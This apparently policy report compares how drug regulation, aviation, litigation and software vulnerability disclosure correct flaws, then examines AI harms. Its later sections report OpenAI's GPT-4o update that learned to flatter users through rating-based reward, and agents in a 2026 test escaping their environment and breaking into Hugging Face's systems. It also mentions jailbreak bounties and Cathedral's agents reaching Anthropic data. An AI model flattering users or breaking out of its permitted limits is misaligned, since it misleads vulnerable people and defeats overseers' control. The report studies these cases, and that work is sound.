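A finder may need help if the vendor doesn't answer or if the flaw is in a component that many companies use. A coordinator then tracks down the right people and tries to get them to agree on a publication date. The oldest coordinator, CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, was founded in 1988 after the Morris worm, a program that copied itself between machines, disrupted thousands of computers. CERT/CC normally publishes flaws after 45 days.

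Everyone also needs a common name for the flaw. The CVE Program (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each flaw a number, such as CVE-2025-48530. MITRE, the non-profit that also handles the airlines' pooled data, runs the programme with US government money. Several hundred vendors and other organisations assign the numbers. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) then adds a severity score, the type of flaw and the affected versions. With this information, a hospital can automatically check thousands of computers for known flaws instead of reading every vendor's notices.

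### How long should a finder wait?

Keeping a flaw secret protects users only until an attacker finds it independently. Vendors worry that a deadline for publishing a flaw will force them to rush out a bad patch, or that criminals will learn about the flaw before users can fix it. Many researchers reply that without a deadline, some vendors would leave flaws unfixed for years, and users wouldn't know to protect themselves.

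*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) tested whether disclosing a flaw publicly speeds up its repair, using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website. Once a flaw was public, the vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day. For example, if the daily chance rose from 1% to 2.5%, the median wait would fall from 69 days to 27.

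The result depends on comparing flaws of similar severity. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) plotted the study's data, which covers 2001 to 2003, and found that vendors took longer to patch the public flaws than the private ones. A likely reason is that finders kept the most dangerous flaws private and vendors fixed those first. The blog's attempt to correct for severity fitted the data poorly, so it doesn't settle how large the effect of disclosure is.

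Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes a study of 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. Publishing working attack code before a patch existed did not make companies fix flaws faster, and it gave criminals a head start.

Google Project Zero's logs record how long vendors take to fix vulnerabilities when they face a deadline. The 2026 column uses the log as of 3 November, and the medians are calculated from the individual fix times.

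| Project Zero's reports | June–December 2025 | January–3 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 37 | 57 |
| Median time to fix | 75 days | 42 days |
| Fixed after more than 90 days | 13 | 3 |
| Still open at the last update | 1 | 50 (44 not yet due, 6 overdue) |

Vendors have probably sped up less than these medians suggest. Almost half of the 2026 reports were still open, and the medians include only finished repairs, so they leave out slow ones still under way. The mix of products also changed. The maintainers of FreeType, a library for drawing text, fixed four flaws, each within four days. Five of the six overdue reports concerned Google's own products.

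AI has strengthened the case for shorter deadlines. Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for flaws in other people's software. From January 2027, it will give vendors 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, instead of 90, according to *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026). Flaws that attackers are already exploiting keep their 7-day deadline. Anthropic argues that another model is increasingly likely to find the same flaw, and that models can now help write the fix.

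Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension to the new deadlines for a vendor that is making progress, and more time for unusually complex repairs. Anthropic has also let its existing deadlines pass. The security firm VulnCheck complained that ten flaws were more than 90 days old and still unpublished. In November 2026, Anthropic gave maintainers 30 more days before it would publish overdue serious flaws.

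### A released patch still has to be installed

A web browser can update itself overnight, but a hospital may have to test a patch on its scanners before installing it. A phone maker has to build a supplier's fix into its own software and then send out an update. For 46 of the 57 flaws fixed in 2026, Project Zero doesn't know when the first user's device was protected.

Some companies don't know that a supplier is working on a fix. Willis (2025), of Project Zero, announced that the team would name the vendor, product and deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, but keep the technical details private. Companies that use the product can then watch for the fix and prepare to pass it on.

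Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* tracked whether organisations installed fixes for flaws in edge devices, such as the firewalls between a company's network and the internet. Organisations fully repaired only about 54% of these flaws over the year, and the median repair took 32 days. Attackers are often faster. VulnCheck first saw evidence of exploitation for 884 flaws in 2025, and attacks on about 29% of them had begun on or before the day the CVE entry came out.

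Those 884 are a small minority, since the CVE Program published more than 48,000 entries that year. It is difficult to know which few are urgent, but an organisation that installs every patch at once may break working systems to fix vulnerabilities that nobody would have exploited.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) decides how quickly civilian federal agencies must repair software flaws. In May 2026 it gave them three days to repair an exploited flaw in software for managing phones. A June directive replaced the fixed deadlines CISA had used since 2021 with ones that depend on whether the system is exposed, whether attackers are using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much damage it could do. These orders resemble an airworthiness directive, such as the one that required airlines to repair their A320s before flying them again. But they don't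 bind private companies, and most businesses can legally keep running an unpatched server.

### Do repairs lead to better designs?

A patch usually corrects a few lines of code, and the same programmers can make the same mistake the next day. Memory-safety flaws are the best example. A program might set aside memory for ten letters, and the flaw lets it write an eleventh over something else. C and C++, the languages used to write most operating systems, largely leave it to programmers to prevent this. Rust, a newer language, automatically blocks most such mistakes when the program is built or when it runs.

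Google's Android phone operating system is a good test of whether changing the programming language works. This table combines figures from Google (2022), The Hacker News (2025), Privacy Guides' *Less Than 20% of New Vulnerabilities in Android are Memory Safety Related* (2025) and Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025).

| Year | Memory-safety share of Android's vulnerabilities | Number of memory-safety flaws | New low-level code |
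|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% | 223 | Almost all C and C++ |
| 2022 | 35% | 85 | About 21% Rust |
| 2024 | 24% | Fewer than 50 | Google wrote similar amounts of Rust and C++ |
| 2025 | Under 20% | Not given | Google wrote slightly more Rust than C++ |

Google did this without rewriting most of its old code. Flaws are concentrated in new code, because people gradually find and fix the ones in old code. Google estimated in 2024 that five-year-old code has between a third and a seventh as many flaws per line as new code. Writing only the new parts in a safer language can therefore quickly reduce the total number of flaws, even while millions of lines of C++ remain.

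Vander Stoep reports one potential memory-safety flaw in about 5 million lines of Android's Rust code, compared with around 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. One case is too few to estimate the Rust rate precisely, but even about one flaw per million lines, roughly the highest rate compatible with that count, would be a thousand times lower than the rate for C and C++. However, the Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to search it for flaws.

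That one flaw was a near miss. Google caught it before release, and another safeguard would have kept attackers from using it. The engineers still investigated and found that their crash reports didn't make this kind of error clear. They corrected the reports and began preparing new training on the parts of Rust where programmers can bypass some of the checks.

The overall benefit to security is smaller than the table suggests. If the 223 memory-safety flaws in 2019 were 76% of the total, Android had about 70 reported flaws of other kinds that year. The same calculation gives about 160 for 2022. Researchers may have turned to other kinds of flaw as memory errors became scarcer, or Android may have contained more of these other flaws. Google has said that memory-safety flaws tend to be more severe, so Android's security probably still improved.

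The lesson took decades to change how Android was built. The Morris worm exploited a memory-safety flaw in 1988, but Rust, a language designed to prevent such flaws, had its first stable release only in 2015, and Google announced support for it in Android in 2021. CVE entries helped by letting people count these flaws. In 2019 a Microsoft engineer reported that about 70% of the vulnerabilities the company patched each year were memory-safety flaws, and Google found a similar share among serious flaws in its Chrome browser. As with the anaesthetists' closed claims, pooling the records showed that the method was at fault, in this case the way the software was written.

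A safer language can also save money. Google's Android engineers spent about 25% less time reviewing Rust changes than C++ changes, and had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size. The comparison wasn't randomised, but the changes were similar in size and made by overlapping groups of programmers.

Other classes of flaw remain common after just as many reports. SQL injection, in which a program runs a user's text as a database command, has been public knowledge since 1998, and programmers have long had a reliable way to prevent it. It still came second on MITRE's 2025 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses. Cross-site scripting, a similar flaw in web pages, came first. Missing permission checks came fourth, and a programming language can't do much to prevent those, because it doesn't define who should be allowed to see a medical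 record, for example.

Memory errors also persist outside projects like Android. They account for about two thirds of the public CVE entries that Anthropic lists for flaws its models found. The share is partly due to the choice of projects, many of which are written in C, but these include programs that much of the internet depends on. Their maintainers, some of them volunteers, can't easily switch to another language. Many vendors have little reason to switch, because buyers can't see the code and most software licences limit what the vendor owes if the software fails.

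### The strain of 2025 and 2026

On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that its contract to run the CVE Program would expire the next day. The warning showed that software vendors worldwide were relying on one contract with one government. CISA extended the contract for 11 months at the last moment. The programme got a protected budget line in January 2026, and in June a proposed amendment to a US defence bill would have written it into law, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy.

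The NVD fell behind in early 2024 and never caught up. *Policy Pulse* reports that by May 2026 it had marked 29,000 waiting entries as "Not Scheduled". These flaws have CVE numbers, but a hospital's scanning software may lack the severity scores and version lists it needs to act on them. *Policy Pulse* also reports that CISA said in an August directive that CVE is not a comprehensive list of vulnerabilities, and told agencies to repair unlisted flaws too.

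Meanwhile AI is finding flaws far faster than people can deal with them. At a conference in July, people who handle reports and assign numbers described a sharp rise in their workload, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026). Anthropic's dashboard shows where the work piles up:

| Flaws found with Claude models, as of 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
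| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some without outside review | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws reported to them, compared with 14% (75 of 530) in May. Reports had grown almost tenfold since then and repairs had roughly kept pace, but the number of reported flaws still unpatched had risen from 455 to 4,458. Many of the reports were recent, and some of those flaws will be patched. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that its programme to secure software had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, although finding flaws was easier than ever.

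A 30-day deadline will help users only if maintainers can produce patches that quickly. If they can't, Anthropic will publish flaws that have no patch. Anthropic includes a suggested patch in its reports where possible, and it agrees on a manageable pace with a project before sending a large batch of reports.

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. They must send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix, through a single European platform. They must also report severe security incidents.

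The duty doesn't cover flaws that nobody has exploited, so it leaves most near misses to voluntary disclosure. Security experts warned in a 2023 open letter that a government store of unpatched flaws would attract spies and criminals. The Act may affect design more from December 2027, when manufacturers will have to build products to security standards and generally supply security updates for at least five years.

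### Extending disclosure to AI models

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues for a similar system for AI. Outsiders use general-purpose models in more languages, jobs and situations than a developer's staff can test. But a person who finds a flaw may not know whom to tell, or may fear being sued or losing their account. They may post it on social media, tell only one developer or keep quiet.

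The paper makes three proposals. Researchers would use a standard report that describes the flaw, the affected systems and how to reproduce it. Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover more than security, with a safe harbour for researchers who follow the rules. A shared body would then pass each report to every company the flaw might affect, because a flaw in one model often appears in others and in the products built on them.

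Standards that connect models to other software create the same problem. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in products built around the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic introduced for linking AI assistants to other systems. Vendors had fixed the five flaws the firm had made public, but had not yet fixed many of those it had reported privately. In *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, Anthropic has proposed that model developers tell each other about significant risks and ways to reduce them.

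Legal protection is incomplete even for ordinary security research. The US Justice Department told its prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. In July 2026 a US judge ordered the deletion of published research on iPhone security because it contained trade secrets, according to *Policy Pulse*. Someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias or bad medical advice has even less protection, since that may not count as security research. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a new exemption from copyright law for such work.

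Most protection therefore comes from companies' own promises. *Policy Pulse* describes a guide for vendors on running disclosure programmes, which US, British, Dutch and Japanese agencies had published earlier that July and which includes suggested safe-harbour wording. A dispute in October showed that such wording can matter a great deal.

Cathedral, a security start-up, used AI agents to look for flaws under Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reports. Cathedral says the agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages in less than 12 hours. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that Cathedral had spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before getting in through another company's. Anthropic said it had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral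 reported it, and cut off access the same day.

Anthropic also accused Cathedral of breaking the bounty's rules and failing to disclose everything it had done, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026). Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum. Alex Stamos, a security executive who read Cathedral's draft report for *The Washington Post*, thought that the problems were real and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

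Under the rules Anthropic published in May 2026, researchers must go no further than they need to prove a flaw, and must not read communications except by accident. People can reasonably disagree about how much proof is enough, particularly when an agent is doing the looking, and the rules leave that decision to Anthropic. The company promises not to sue only if, in its "sole determination", the researcher acted in good faith. A pilot can report to NASA, which has no stake in the matter, but a researcher who embarrasses a company has to rely on that company's judgement. The company's promise also doesn't bind the makers of any other software involved.

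The same bounty excludes what the model itself writes or does. Anthropic asks people to send harmful answers, hallucinations and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) to a separate email address. Developers do sometimes pay for model flaws. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in 2024 for jailbreaks that worked across many dangerous topics, and OpenAI offered $25,000 in 2025 for one that defeated GPT-5's safeguards on ten biology and chemistry questions. OpenAI chose the participants and had them sign non-disclosure agreements, so other developers could learn little from the results. These bounties also covered only deliberate misuse, so they wouldn't have paid someone for noticing that a chatbot encouraged a teenager's delusions.

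### Why a harmful tendency doesn't fit a CVE entry

Some AI flaws fit the existing system well. In 2025 Microsoft assigned a CVE number to a flaw that could have let outsiders extract data through its Copilot assistant. Microsoft could identify the product, fix it and tell customers it had done so.

Suppose a chatbot agrees with users' delusions in 2% of very long conversations. A CVE entry normally identifies a specific weakness and the versions that have it, but this behaviour depends on what the user says, and the developer may update the model without changing its name. Nobody has agreed on the rate at which agreeableness becomes a flaw. A competitor's model may behave the same way even if it shares no code. The developer can't fix the behaviour by replacing a faulty line of code, and retraining may fix it in tests but not in real conversations.

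Accidental harm from AI also involves no attacker. *When it comes to AI incidents*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, points out that security teams decide when to publish by weighing how much an attacker already knows and could do. If they demand the same details about an accidental harm, they may obscure what matters most, such as who was hurt and how. The case for secrecy is also weaker, since parents whose children talk to a chatbot gain nothing from waiting 90 days to learn that it caused harm.

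## Which of the four changes designs fastest, and why?

Aviation appears to change later designs fastest, though the evidence comes from only a few cases. Two well-known crashes led to new requirements for aircraft within two to five years. Vulnerability disclosure repairs existing products fastest, typically 6 to 11 weeks after a report, but the software industry has been slower to change its designs. It took more than 30 years to get from the Morris worm to a memory-safe language in Android.

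In the table, "study" marks a median across many cases and "case" marks individual examples. The drug detection figure comes from Onakpoya and colleagues and covers drugs launched after 1960 and later withdrawn. The 4.2-year figure comes from Downing and colleagues, and the software repair times come from Project Zero's logs and Verizon.

| System | Detection | Use restriction | Repair in use | Design change | Who can compel a correction | Do competitors learn? | What it misses |
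|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug safety monitoring | 4 years from launch to first published report (study) | 4.2 years from approval (study) | Rarely possible | 7 years for RotaTeq; 15 years for the heart-rhythm guidelines (cases) | Regulators | Yes, from labels and published signals | Small increases in common illnesses |
| Aviation | Immediate for crashes (cases) | 9 days after the Lion Air crash; 44 days after the Washington collision (cases) | 1 month for the A320; 2 years for the 737 MAX (cases) | 2–5 years from the crash (cases) | Regulators, but not accident investigators | Yes, from orders and public reports | Patterns split across several databases |
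| Tort litigation | Nearly 8 years from the first linked death at GM (case) | 21 months from Sewell Setzer's death at Character.AI (case) | 8½ years at GM; 5½ months for ChatGPT's parental controls (cases) | No clear case | Courts, though most lawsuits settle | Often not, if the settlement is secret | Harm that nobody sues over |
| Vulnerability disclosure | Unknown | Rarely used | 42–75 days from report to fix; 32 days to install on edge devices (studies) | About 33 years for memory safety (case) | Usually nobody; CISA for US federal agencies | Yes, after publication | Flaws nobody looks for; harm without an attacker |

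The tort row is the least certain, because regulators and the press may have done more than the lawsuits to bring about the chatbot changes. GM approved a stronger switch for new cars nine months after the first death linked to the old one, but no lawsuit prompted that change.

### What the times leave out

These times are measured from different events. Project Zero starts counting when it tells the vendor about a flaw, so its figures leave out the time it took to find the flaw. If a flaw sat in a phone for five years before anyone found it, a repair six weeks after the vendor was told would still count as 42 days. The A320's month starts at the first injuries, and the 4.2 years for drugs start at approval.

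The periods being compared also end at different events. The aviation figures for design change end when a new requirement becomes law, which may be years before an airline flies an aircraft designed to meet it, whereas RotaTeq's seven years end with a finished vaccine. Comparing rules with rules is fairer. European regulators first advised companies to test for heart-rhythm effects seven years after the 1990 terfenadine case, and the international guidelines took 15. Aviation is still faster, but by less than the table suggests if the European advice counts as a rule.

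Famous cases such as rofecoxib are a poor guide to ordinary ones. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) followed 560 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2019. For 430 of them, the FDA took none of the major safety actions the study counted, either because the drugs were safe enough or because nobody found the harm.

The same study shows how hard it is to tell whether a system has sped up. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA stronger powers over drugs already on sale. Among drugs that faced a safety action within five years of approval, the median wait fell from 3.1 years before the change to 1.8 years after. But that comparison covers only 34 drugs from before and 57 from after, and it leaves out drugs that faced no safety action in that time. When Doernberg and colleagues analysed all the drugs and adjusted for differences between them, the estimate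 still suggested faster action, but chance could explain it.

A quick correction can also be wrong. The FAA issued its first directive on the 737 MAX nine days after the first crash, and the second crash followed four months later. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) examined how the FDA handled potential signals from its database of drug safety reports. HCPLive, a medical news site, reports that the FDA had resolved 413 of 603 signals by the end of 2021 and had acted on 78% of those, mostly by changing labels. The researchers found relevant published studies for 57 of the resolved signals, and at least one study supported the FDA's action in only 17 of those cases. The other decisions may still have been right, since a published study can easily be too small to detect a rare harm.

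### Five conditions for a fast correction

Repairs tend to be quick when units already in use can be changed easily, as when a phone downloads a patch. But easy installation shortens only the last part of a repair. The faulty program on the 737 MAX was also software, and its repair still took two years.

Cheap repairs may delay better designs. A company that faces an expensive recall has a strong reason to build the next model differently, while a software vendor can keep patching memory errors one at a time, as most did for decades. Cheap patching only partly explains the delay, because Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors, arrived late and retraining programmers is expensive.

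It also helps if an investigator can reproduce the fault. A security researcher can often give the vendor steps that trigger a flaw every time, but a doctor could not reliably trigger a heart attack by giving a patient rofecoxib. The nearest equivalent for a drug is a reaction that returns when the patient takes the drug again. *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update* (Insani, Pacurariu and colleagues, 2018) tested how much this matters, using 172 signals that EMA's safety committee assessed between 2012 and 2016.

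The committee's assessments led to new product information for 65% of signals that included a repeated reaction in the same patient and 56% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. The difference was much larger for plausible mechanisms. When the assessment discussed one, even a hypothetical one, 73% of signals led to a change, compared with 39% when it did not. Regulators seem to be influenced more by an explanation of the harm than by its repetition in one patient.

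The CDC postponed use of the RotaShield vaccine without knowing how it might cause bowel obstruction, because the number of cases was worrying enough. A regulator can restrict a product's use once it has good reason to suspect the product, without first learning what is wrong, as an engineer must before repairing it.

A third condition is that one party controls the fix. Samsung could correct its own image code in 36 days, while a flaw in a shared component isn't fully fixed until every company that uses the component updates its products. But GM controlled both the design of its switch and the decision to recall it, and still took more than eight years because its engineers didn't realise how dangerous the fault was. In the A320 case, many separate airlines had to repair their own aircraft, yet nearly all of them finished within days because regulators had ordered it.

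Orders and deadlines are the fourth condition. The obvious counterexample is the NTSB, which can only recommend changes but reported in 2019 that recipients act favourably on more than 80% of its recommendations on average. Investigators with a good reputation can evidently achieve a lot without legal power.

That percentage doesn't show how long the changes took, though, and the NTSB had about 1,200 recommendations open at any one time. The FAA's record looks worse. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* examined 1,396 aviation recommendations that the NTSB had sent to the FAA since 2000. For nearly a quarter, the NTSB either closed the case as unacceptable or replaced the recommendation after another crash. In 1996 GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency, recommended that the FAA set target dates for the safety recommendations it accepted, and the Transportation Department agreed.

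A deadline speeds up only the step it covers. The 15-day reporting limit for US drug companies starts only when the company learns of a reaction. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* estimates what would have happened if reports had reached the FDA within 15 days of the reaction itself. For rosuvastatin, a cholesterol drug that can cause muscle tissue to break down, the signal would have appeared four to seven months sooner.

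The last condition is protection for the people who report. NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation depends on it, but a copy that NASA runs for railways had disappointing results. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, dams, pesticides and rail. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined NASA's system, and some of those left because they thought it wasn't working. Protection does little for a train driver whose employer hasn't joined. Wei and Heim attribute the aviation system's success partly to the FAA's early work to win over the people who would use it.

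Unprotected reporters sometimes get quick results. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers* describes 11 clinicians who suffered repercussions after reporting very serious drug reactions. Ten of the 13 warnings that followed reactions in the study came in the same year as the first published report or the year after. However, the study could include only reactions that somebody had reported, so it would miss clinicians who kept quiet out of fear. Protection is meant to prevent the delay their silence causes.

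These five conditions explain repairs better than design changes. SQL injection meets the first three: programmers can fix it with little work, anyone can reproduce it, and the owner of the program can usually correct it alone. Yet it remains one of the most common flaws in new software. When a whole industry did change its designs, somebody had usually turned the lesson into a test or requirement for every new product, as with heart-rhythm screening for drugs and terrain warnings for airliners. Android is an exception. Google adopted Rust without any such requirement, but it had counted how many of its own flaws came from memory errors and could choose its own programming language.

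### When liability works better than regulation

Regulators issue most orders and requirements, which raises the question of what lawsuits add. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four considerations for choosing between regulation and lawsuits: whether the regulator or the company knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm it might cause, whether it would actually be sued, and how much each system costs to run.

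Liability works well when the company knows more than the regulator. To write a good safety rule for heaters, an official has to know what each precaution costs and how many fires it would prevent. Under strict liability, where the maker pays for harm even if it was careful, a court only has to establish that the heater caused the fire and how much damage the fire did. The maker can then decide which precautions are worth their cost. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, notes that a negligence rule loses this advantage because the court must work out how much care was enough.

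Regulation works better when the harm could exceed what the firm owns. Suppose a firm with $100,000 in assets has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but the firm can't lose more than $100,000, so its expected loss is only $1,000. It has no financial reason to spend $5,000 on a precaution that would remove the risk, even though the precaution would prevent expected harm worth twice its cost.

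Regulation also does better when injured people don't know what hurt them. A man who had a heart attack while taking rofecoxib couldn't tell whether he would have had it anyway. In theory, courts can make up for missing lawsuits by raising damages. If a company pays for only a share *q* of the harm it causes, the right award is the harm divided by *q*. For the heater whose victims sue and win one time in ten, the award for a $100,000 fire would be $1 million. But courts rarely know *q*. Fewer than 2% of negligent injuries in New York hospitals led to a claim, so awards would have to be more than 50 times the harm, and a hospital might well be unable to pay them.

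Liability can be cheaper to run because nobody has to spend anything until harm occurs, which saves a lot when accidents are rare. But waiting for harm also makes it a slow way to learn. A drug regulator can demand another trial because it suspects a problem, while a court has to wait until someone is injured and then for the evidence.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that because both systems have gaps, using them together is generally better than relying on either alone. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) is more concerned with courts' mistakes. It argues that unpredictable verdicts can keep companies from doing useful things, so in some situations a company that meets a safety standard should face smaller penalties or no liability at all. Full immunity would limit learning, however,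 because there would be no lawsuit and so no discovery, and the Meltons' lawyer could not have questioned GM's engineer under oath.

More liability doesn't necessarily produce better designs sooner, either. *Product Liability and Innovation* (National Academies, 1994) cites research in which higher liability costs encouraged research and development when expected liability was low or moderate, and discouraged it only when liability was very high. Makers of small aircraft seem to have faced very high liability. Cessna stopped building piston-engine aircraft in 1986, but according to the same volume, it was still paying $20 million a year in liability costs in 1993 and fighting about 200 lawsuits over the old planes. Design improvements in the industry had slowed, and some companies had left it.

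### How the systems help and obstruct each other

Each system produces evidence that another can use. The Meltons' lawsuit led to a recall that the road safety regulator had failed to seek. Crash investigators publish measurements that injured passengers can use in court, and CISA turns reports of exploited software flaws into orders for federal agencies. The FDA's *Potential Signals of Serious Risks/New Safety Information*, a quarterly list, identifies drugs suspected of causing harm before the agency has decided whether they did. Competitors with similar drugs can then check their own data, and lawyers can begin looking for clients.

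That last use explains why people who see a problem may prefer not to write it down. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. They also warn that companies afraid of litigation may deliberately keep fewer records. A contributor to the National Academies volume similarly complained that a carmaker's proposal for a better brake could end up in court as evidence that the old one was bad.

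Secrecy solves this problem but keeps the information from other people who need it. If courts can't see a physician's report, the injured patient may never learn what happened. The rules that encourage airlines to share flight data also limit what the NTSB can get, and a confidential settlement hides a defect from competitors whose products have the same one.

Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely both help an industry learn and hold companies to account, because the two aims need opposite rules. People report their own mistakes more readily to an agency that can't punish them, but someone has to be able to punish a company that ignores a known danger. Aviation does both by dividing the work among NASA, the NTSB and the FAA.

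Accountability can also prevent harm without a promise of protection. Wei and Heim describe research by Kesari (2023) on American state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general. These laws reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10%, possibly because companies took more care with data when they knew they would have to report a theft. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thief had taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by about 13% in states that closed this loophole.

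## What happens now when a general-purpose AI model causes harm?

When a general-purpose AI model causes harm, its developer usually carries out most of the learning loop alone. The developer holds the records, decides what to investigate and can change the model without asking anyone. The process can be very fast, as in April 2025, when OpenAI began correcting a faulty ChatGPT update three days after starting to release it. But in 2026 the company may have taken nearly eight weeks to notice that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website.

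### The update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Users, AI experts and former executives soon complained that the chatbot praised almost any idea, including delusional and destructive ones (VentureBeat, 2025).

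OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company withdrew the update. The release finished on Friday 25 April, and staff spent the weekend watching how people used the new version. By Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The repair was complete five days after the first users got the update. As with most of the grounded A320s, an earlier version was available to restore.

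Before OpenAI released the update, automated tests of its behaviour generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some experienced staff who tested it thought it felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style. None of the tests used to approve a release measured flattery, even though OpenAI's researchers had discussed the risk for some time. The company gave more weight to the users' reaction than to its testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

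The likely cause was the model's training. OpenAI trains a model partly by rewarding answers that score well on several measures, and the update added a new measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this measure, combined with other changes that had each looked beneficial, weakened the main measure that had limited flattery. The trial with users was therefore a poor safeguard, because a model that has learned to please people will probably do well in a test of whether people like it.

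OpenAI also began adding a test for flattery to its release process and said it would block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the metrics looked good. It published all this on 2 May, eight days after the release began. The software developer Willison (2025), who had found OpenAI's first explanation thin, compared this second one to a good engineering report on a system failure. Competitors could learn from it that users' ratings can push a model towards flattery, which they could not have established from screenshots of bad answers.

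However, restoring the earlier GPT-4o didn't mean the model was safe. Adam Raine, the teenager whose parents later sued OpenAI, died on 11 April, two weeks before the update, so the update played no part in his death, whatever part ChatGPT may have played.

### Counting users in distress

Anyone using the flattering version could see what was wrong with it. It is much harder to notice a chatbot making a small share of its users more ill, because each of them talks to it alone. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated what percentage of users showed signs of distress in their conversations. The last column applies those percentages to the 800 million weekly users that TechBriefly (2025) cites.

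| Sign in conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong in more than one row, so the figures can't be added to get a total. They also don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed or helped. As with suicides among its users, finding that out would take a comparison with similar people who use it less.

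Signs of possible psychosis or mania are so rare in users' messages that even their count is uncertain. OpenAI estimated that they appear in about one message in 10,000. In a million messages, a detector that caught 99% of those cases and wrongly flagged 1% of the other messages would find 99 of the 100 real cases and raise about 10,000 false alarms. If the false-alarm rate fell to 0.9%, the number of flagged messages would drop by about 1,000, ten times the number of real cases, even if users' behavior stayed the same. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods improved, and that later figures might not be comparable.

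The company had already updated GPT-5, by then ChatGPT's main model, to respond better. It estimated that answers falling short of its standards had become 65% less common in conversations about severe mental illness or suicide, and about 80% less common in those about emotional reliance. But it did not give the starting rates. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% of answers to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. With more than a million people a week showing signs of suicidal intent, the starting rate makes a big difference to how many still get a bad answer.

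OpenAI also asked psychiatrists and psychologists to compare the new model's answers in difficult conversations with GPT-4o's. They judged 39% to 52% fewer of the new model's answers undesirable, depending on the topic. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so even experts don't always agree on what a good answer is. These results are decent evidence that the model's answers improved, but they don't show whether fewer users came to harm, which would be the real test of the correction.

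The most lasting change may be to OpenAI's tests. The company added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models, and built the new tests around cases its existing models handled badly. Drug companies came to screen for dangerous heart rhythms in a similar way, but OpenAI's tests apply only to its own products.

### Harm during testing

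The best-documented cases of 2026 involved agents. Several happened while developers were still training or testing a model, so they were not failures of a product in public use. Testing can still do real damage, and some of these agents affected organisations that had no part in the test.

During a security test in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

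| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents breaking the limits set for them |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to suspicious activity, but they let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an internal system fails, then resumes testing |
| 8–13 July | The intrusion takes place |
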